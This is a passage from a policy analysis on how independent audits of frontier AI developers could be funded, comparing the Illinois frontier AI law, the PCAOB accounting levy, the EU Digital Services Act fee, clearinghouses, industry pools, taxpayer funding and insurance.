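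The threshold in Illinois answers that objection, but it exempts some companies that could build dangerous systems: small companies, and large ones that have found a way to train capable models with less than $10^{26}$ calculations. Local Law 144 has no exemption for small employers, so they benefit most from a software supplier's shared audit. A similar arrangement could work for small companies that build products on a large developer's model. One audit of the model would cover part of the risk for all of them, though each would still have to test what it had added.

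Auditors are scarce too. Illinois requires them to have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, which few organisations have. The independence rule shrinks the supply further. If Anthropic still owns a stake in Goodfire, Goodfire can't audit Anthropic under the act. It could audit OpenAI, because the act doesn't address auditors partly owned by a competitor. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic might also count as a financial interest, which the act doesn't define. METR could do the work without payment, but its donors would then be paying for a rich company's legal obligations.

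Farley and Lansang expect mandates to ease the shortage by creating steady demand, so that more people train as auditors and the public learns to value their work. This seems plausible for Illinois, where a handful of companies know they must buy an audit every year from 2028. The same companies already need outside auditors under the White House accord. But mandates create steady demand only if companies can't opt out. In New York City, where most employers decided the law didn't apply to them, a new audit firm would have struggled to find clients.

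Governments could also employ auditors directly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

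Advanced AI looks more like aviation in these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could review a company's management and security and run tests that use only a model's answers. The study describes how existing systems divide the work but not which perform best, so it can't prove that public auditors would do better.

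By their rough estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this. Two hundred people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $50 million a year. That is five times the initial sum Congress allotted to CAISI's predecessor, and about 15 cents per American. The people who would benefit could easily afford it, but each has almost no reason to write to Congress over such a small amount. A developer that dislikes inspections, however, has good reason to lobby against the budget.

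### Developers and governments outside the law

The audit reports that Illinois requires will appear on public websites, where officials in the other 49 states can read them for free. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act closely follows the definitions and structure of California's and New York's frontier laws, so an audit of a developer's safety plan in Illinois should also check much of what California requires. California gets most of the benefit without having to argue with developers over redactions or take them to court, and any other state can do the same without passing a law.

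This form of free riding does limited damage as long as one state keeps paying. In Illinois, the covered developers bear most of the cost, and a thorough report is just as useful to a reader in Texas. The danger is that everyone comes to depend on the Illinois Attorney General, who has many other cases and answers only to that state's voters. Illinois cities can't help by regulating frontier models themselves, because the act reserves that power to the state.

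A federal law could spread the cost across the country. Illinois has prepared for one by letting developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, if that rule also requires independent audits. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would also violate the Illinois act, so the state could still sue if federal officials did nothing.

Countries have similar reasons to leave auditing to one another, and they may also compete for investment by requiring less of developers. The largest companies, though, would probably save too little to justify a move. The EU applies its rules to any company that sells there, so moving the head office wouldn't help. A developer with $10 billion in revenue that gave up a market providing a tenth of its sales to avoid a $10 million audit would lose $1 billion in revenue.

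Legal penalties put little pressure on a foreign developer that gives its models away. Illinois would probably struggle to collect a $1 million fine from a company in China with no offices or customers in the state, even if thousands of people in Illinois had downloaded its model. But auditors don't need a developer's permission to examine a model that anyone can download, as METR has done with three Chinese ones. A government could therefore order and fund such audits itself, though it would have no practical way to make the developer pay for them.

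## How could a shared fund for AI audits be raised and divided?

The laws above mostly leave each developer to choose and pay its own auditor. With a shared fund, developers would pay the fund and the fund would pay the auditors. Its designers would have to decide who pays in, how to split the bill, who assigns the auditors, and what happens to a developer that doesn't pay. Two existing levies, one on American public companies and one on large online platforms in Europe, offer plenty of experience with raising and dividing the money, but neither pays for assigned auditors.

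### The American accounting levy

The body that Congress created to police the auditors of American public companies is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its main income is a levy called the accounting support fee. A company owes it if its shares were worth more than $75 million on average over the previous year, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and an investment company owes it above $500 million. Each one pays

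$$\text{fee}_i = T\,\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where $T$ is the total to collect and $m_i$ the company's average market value. Investment companies count only a tenth of theirs.

The PCAOB fee totals $306.0 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). If the public companies that owe the fee were worth $70 trillion in total, a company worth $700 billion would pay $2.8 million and one worth $75 million would pay about $300. The early bills were similarly uneven. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* put the share paid by the largest 1,000 companies at 87%, while nearly two thirds of the companies billed owed $1,000 or less.

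A company that pays late owes 6% annual interest, which is a weak deterrent. The stronger penalty is that its auditor is not allowed to sign a clean opinion on its accounts while the fee is overdue. A listed company normally needs that opinion to file its annual report, so skipping a bill of $2.8 million could cost it far more. The rule has a few exceptions, including one that lets the auditor sign once if the company has to make a filing. Non-payment also breaks the law, and PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* says the board may report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A fund that relies on penalties lasts only if skipping the fee costs more than paying it, and the rule about clean opinions achieves this without the board spending anything on fines.

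The government can threaten PCAOB's income, though no single company can. The SEC approves the budget and the fee every year, and the fee for 2026 is 18.4% lower than 2025's. PCAOB's budget is also subject to the automatic cuts to federal spending. SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) puts the amount held back this year at $20.6 million. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, down from $362.1 million, and that the SEC still has to approve it.

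The levy funds checks on auditors, whom companies still hire and pay themselves. An AI levy modelled on it would also fund only those checks, and AI companies would still pay their own auditors.

### The European platform levy

The Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest platforms and search engines, and it charges the companies that run them a fee for the European Commission's supervision. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), so the fee now applies to an AI developer's main product.

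The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services on its list by their monthly users in the EU, with an adjustment for services that joined the list partway through the year. No company's total may exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, a ceiling described by the European Commission (2023) when it set out the detailed rules. For a company with a single service, the fee is roughly

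$$\text{fee}_i=\min\!\left(C\,\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j},\;0.0005\,\Pi_i\right)$$

where $C$ is the total cost, $u_i$ the service's monthly users and $\Pi_i$ the company's profit. A company that made a loss pays nothing.

In 2025 the levy raised €54,819,372, or about €2.3 million on average for each of the 24 services listed at the end of the year. Every company paid by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Euronews (2025) reported a total of €58.2 million for 2024, but the Commission spent only €42.6 million of it, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will credit the remaining €15.7 million against its costs for 2027. Ozono and colleagues had warned that whoever runs a punishment fund might keep the surplus. Publishing the accounts and crediting the surplus automatically makes that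 harder.

The companies have paid promptly, but they have also gone to court. In March 2026, eleven cases over the fee were pending, concerning services run by Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. The sums are small for most of them. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Meta and TikTok complain that the method burdens profitable companies and exempts loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. They have a point, and it would matter even more in AI, where a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money.

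The General Court of the European Union decided the first two cases on a narrower question. The platforms counted their users in different ways, so the Commission had used estimates based on data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted a common method, because each company's share of the bill depends only on relative user numbers. But it held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation to which the European Parliament and national governments can object. The Commission had only attached it to each company's bill.

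The court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, because refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. Both cases were under appeal in March 2026, so those 12 months had not begun. In February 2026, the Commission made the new counting method a lower priority, according to *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026).

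An AI levy could avoid this dispute if the law set out the whole formula and based it on a figure companies already have to report, such as audited revenue. The PCAOB's measure, market value, wouldn't work for every developer, because those whose shares don't trade publicly have no published market value.

### Dividing $120 million

In this illustration, six developers each need two inquiries a year. At METR's estimate of $10 million per inquiry, the total is $120 million. Developers A and B have revenues close to the 2025 revenues of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. The other four revenues are invented.

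| Developer | Revenue, $ billion | Equal shares, $ million | By revenue, $ million | By number of audits, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 68.6 | 20 (2 audits) |
| B | 200 | 20 | 34.3 | 10 (1 audit) |
| C | 50 | 20 | 8.6 | 40 (4 audits) |
| D | 30 | 20 | 5.1 | 30 (3 audits) |
| E | 15 | 20 | 2.6 | 10 (1 audit) |
| F | 5 | 20 | 0.9 | 10 (1 audit) |

Equal shares favour the largest companies. F, the smallest developer, would pay 0.4% of its revenue, 80 times A's 0.005%. If companies paid in proportion to revenue, each would pay 0.017%, but A and B would then cover about $63 million of the cost of auditing their smaller competitors. They could reasonably object that most of their revenue comes from advertising, which has little to do with the risks being audited. Revenue from AI products alone would be a fairer measure, though a company that puts AI into its search engine could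 largely decide how much of its revenue to count.

If every developer gets two inquiries, charging by the number of audits is the same as charging equal shares. The last column instead assumes that the fund sends its 12 inquiries where it sees the most risk. B, E and F then save $10 million each, while C pays twice as much as before. Making the riskiest developers pay the most seems fair, but it gives C good reason to lobby the fund for fewer inquiries. It also discourages developers from reporting incidents, because they may expect a report to lead to a $10 million bill.

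The European ceiling of 0.05% of profit would leave this budget underfunded. Suppose A makes a profit of $120 billion, B makes $60 billion, and the other four make losses. A would pay at most $60 million, B at most $30 million, and the others nothing, so the fund would fall $30 million short. Charging by revenue without a profit ceiling looks like the best of these rules, at least if developers can't leave.

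### What happens if joining is optional

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, assign them to audits and fund the work with an industry fee. They argue that Congress needs to ensure federal agencies can still oversee private auditors, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made the agencies less independent and weakened their expertise. Having a neutral body assign auditors would stop developers from picking lenient ones, as it did for plants in Gujarat. However, the fee would be opt-in, a choice the Gujarat plants did not have.

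To see the danger, suppose the six developers join a clearinghouse that charges by revenue, and each one leaves if its fee is more than the $20 million that its own two inquiries would cost elsewhere. The table shows the fees, in millions of dollars, as the largest remaining members leave one by one.

| Members left | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 68.6 | 34.3 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
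| Five | – | 66.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Four | – | – | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Three | – | – | – | 36.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| Two | – | – | – | – | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| One | – | – | – | – | – | 20.0 |

The smallest developer ends up as the only member, paying for its own audits. Equal shares would prevent this sequence, since nobody pays for anyone else's inquiries, but small developers might be unable to afford membership. Under either rule, a developer that wants no audits saves its whole fee by staying out and can still read whatever the clearinghouse publishes about its members.

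Optional membership also brings back some of the pressure that assigned auditors were meant to remove. A developer couldn't dismiss its auditor, but it could leave the clearinghouse after a harsh report and stop paying its fee, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to be lenient. Requiring members to give several years' notice, and to keep paying during that time, would weaken this threat but might deter some developers from joining.

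Membership could still be worth the fee if it brought benefits that outsiders don't get. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, describe several such benefits for a similar system of licensed private verifiers. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments could refuse to buy from unverified ones. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless somebody proves otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this system, but the two concede that voluntary standards bind only those who opt in.

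Such rewards could attract a careful developer that sells to hospitals or government departments. They offer less to a developer that expects to fail an audit, which is the one the public most needs audited. The legal presumption could also be too generous. If an assigned auditor misses a serious flaw, an injured customer would have to overcome the presumption as well as prove the harm. Under California's new law, an audit is evidence but doesn't settle the case, which gives developers a smaller reward but puts victims at less risk.

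### A pool run by the industry

A plan published by Tech Policy Press in July 2025 would have frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period at one company. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital spending was $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so at that rate each would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, in the same range as the average financial audit fee for a large American company.

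That would cover at least one METR-sized inquiry for each developer, and the fund would grow as the industry did. But because the charge would be based on capital spending, a developer that builds data centres would pay heavily, while one that rents the same computing power would count the rent as an operating cost and owe almost nothing. Google's data centres also serve its search engine and YouTube, so somebody would have to decide what share of each building is for general-purpose AI. Charging for computing power used, whether owned or rented, would treat developers more equally, though an auditor would have to verify the amounts.

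Like the clearinghouse, this fund cannot force a developer to pay. The plan suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the first money by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

That fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. It awards grants for safety research, including work on testing methods. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it independently until the Forum took over in 2025. Competitors can evidently agree to pool a modest sum for research they all find useful. But the original amount would have paid for only about one METR-sized inquiry, and research grants don't expose any member to an embarrassing finding. The change of management also matters for anyone hoping to build on this fund, because a body that picks the developers' auditors shouldn't answer to the developers,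 though one that only distributes research grants perhaps can.

### When rivals pool their money

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a shared fund is such an agreement. Sharing the cost of audits is unlikely to cause legal trouble by itself. The risk grows if rivals use the fund to discuss prices or release dates, or to exclude another company.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests influenced by the manufacturer's competitors, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply customers who used the burner. The US Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead. If an AI fund denied a start-up a certificate, and the cloud companies among the fund's members then refused to host the start-up's model, the start-up could make much the same complaint.

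Punishment funds depend on fining those who don't support them. If Google and OpenAI jointly penalised a competitor for not supporting such a fund, they might be organising an illegal boycott.

The independent non-profit in the Tech Policy Press plan would help by keeping each member's confidential information from the other members' staff. American law also limits the damages that members of a joint research venture can face, provided they notify the authorities about the venture. That protection might cover shared work on test methods. Neither measure would allow members to punish outsiders. A levy set by a legislature avoids most of this difficulty, because a company that pays what the law requires hasn't made an agreement with its rivals.

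### Who bears the cost in the end?

A company can sometimes pass the cost of a levy on to others. SEC chair Paul Atkins says the accounting support fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" (quoted in King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026). An AI levy would also work like a tax, and its design would affect who ends up paying.

A fixed fee of $20 million doesn't depend on how much a developer sells. If the developer already charges its most profitable price, raising that price would reduce its profit, so its shareholders bear the fee. But in the longer run, a fixed fee could drive out small developers or discourage new ones, and the remaining companies might then charge more.

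A fee based on revenue rises with every sale, so a developer has a reason to raise its prices. In a competitive market where every seller owes the levy, customers bear approximately

$$\frac{e_S}{e_S+e_D}$$

of it, where $e_S$ measures how strongly sellers respond to a change in price and $e_D$ how strongly buyers do. If sellers respond twice as strongly as buyers, customers bear two thirds. If some sellers don't owe the levy, the others can't raise their prices without losing customers to them, so shareholders bear more. That is a further handicap for an opt-in fee.

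Workers could bear part of the cost of a levy through lower pay or less hiring. Top AI researchers probably wouldn't, since a competitor would hire them. A developer might instead take the money from its own safety testing, and the public would then gain outside audits but lose some internal testing. The levy could discourage this by requiring the fund's auditors to report how much testing each developer does itself.

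The amounts are tiny compared with the companies' sales. If the companies passed the whole $120 million on to customers in proportion to revenue, a $20 monthly subscription would cost about a third of a cent more. The burden on customers is therefore a weak argument against a levy of this size on developers, though a small developer charged a flat $20 million would have a much stronger objection.

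### Should taxpayers pay instead?

Governments could instead fund audits from general taxes. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, called for more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming. Its *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) lists training, research, prizes, datasets and computing power as possible forms of support. The agency also wanted the government to be able to run evaluations itself in case private auditors fell short.

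Taxation fits the way an audit's benefits are spread, since many go to people outside the industry. Nobody can opt out, and no judge has to decide how to count ChatGPT's users. The whole $120 million would cost about 35 cents per American. But taxpayers would be buying $20 million of audits a year for each developer, including the richest companies in the world, and a developer whose systems needed more inspection wouldn't pay any more for it. Legislators could also cut the audits when public funds run short. They can reduce the PCAOB's funding too, but they have less reason to, because cutting its levy saves money for the audited companies rather than taxpayers.

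A government can divide the costs between a levy and its general budget. In 2025, the European Commission spent €3.6 million from the general EU budget on work under the Digital Services Act that the levy doesn't cover, such as monitoring national legislation. PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* also reports that the Commission planned no such charge for a related law on competition in digital markets.

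The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes a stricter division for AI. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. This would stop a developer from buying influence over the standards, but the accounting system suggests the ban may go further than necessary. The PCAOB also collects a compulsory fee from public companies for the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules those companies follow. A company that dislikes a new rule can't reduce its fee in protest. Voluntary contributions from half a dozen AI developers would give each of them much more influence.

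### Should insurers pay?

Insurers have an interest in inspections because they pay when something goes wrong. Tech Policy Press traces Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An AI insurer could likewise require audits, choose the auditors and charge careful developers less. The developer would still pay through its premium, but the auditor would work for the insurer, which loses money if the auditor misses a flaw.

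An insurer has a financial interest in preventing damage only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose an audit costs $10 million and the policy pays up to $500 million. The insurer gains from buying the audit if it lowers the chance of a full payout by more than 2 percentage points. If the accident would do $5 billion of damage, the audit would be worth its cost to the public if it lowered the chance by more than 0.2 points, but the insurer wouldn't pay for a reduction that small. Higher compulsory cover would narrow the gap, if any insurer were willing to sell it.

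Boilers also explode one at a time, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once and leave an insurer with claims it couldn't pay. Insurers have little past experience from which to estimate the odds. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't set a price until the law makes clear who is responsible for which harms. If courts don't hold a developer liable for bad medical advice, for example, its insurer has no reason to test for it.

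Insurers would have their own free-rider problem. If one published a thorough audit, its competitors could use the findings to price their policies without paying for an inspection. The insurer would therefore have good reason to keep the report confidential, and the public would learn little more than that someone was willing to insure the developer.
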